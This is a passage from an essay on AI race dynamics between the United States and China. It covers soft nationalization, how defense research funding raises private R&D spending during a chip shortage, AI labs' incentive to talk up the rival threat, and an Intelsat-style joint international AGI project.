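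The Cairo Review warns that each side takes the other's steps as proof of a military program. Chinese analysts point to Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. American analysts often assume that the state effectively controls Chinese labs, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry. Soft nationalization could therefore speed up a race even if both governments only wanted more oversight.

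Public money might add to private racing in a more ordinary way, by leading companies to spend more on their own research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied how government research spending affects companies' research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on 26 industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations, and on individual French companies. Governments may favor industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this, the study looked at changes caused by defense spending, which depends more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects.

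"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5%. Companies used the money to hire more researchers, not just to pay higher salaries. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so defense spending in one country can lead to more research in rival countries.

The effect would probably be smaller in a drought. Companies can respond to a defense contract by hiring, but they couldn't buy more chips, so part of the extra money would only raise rents. The effect would also be smaller if investors had lost all confidence in AI. Where private money was still available, though, public funding would more likely add to the race than replace the private part of it.

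Labs that needed public money would also have a reason to make the rival sound more threatening. OpenAI has already argued that some regulations, including limits on using copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. During a shortage, when labs had fewer investors to turn to, that argument could be worth billions of dollars to a lab.

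Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a less hostile way to combine the two, an AGI project that several governments would run jointly. One version follows Intelsat, an international organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. In this version, according to Forethought, members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and not as a weapon. A hardware shortage might make a joint project more attractive, since no member could buy enough chips to go ahead alone. But if the coalition left China out, China would probably see it as one more competitor.
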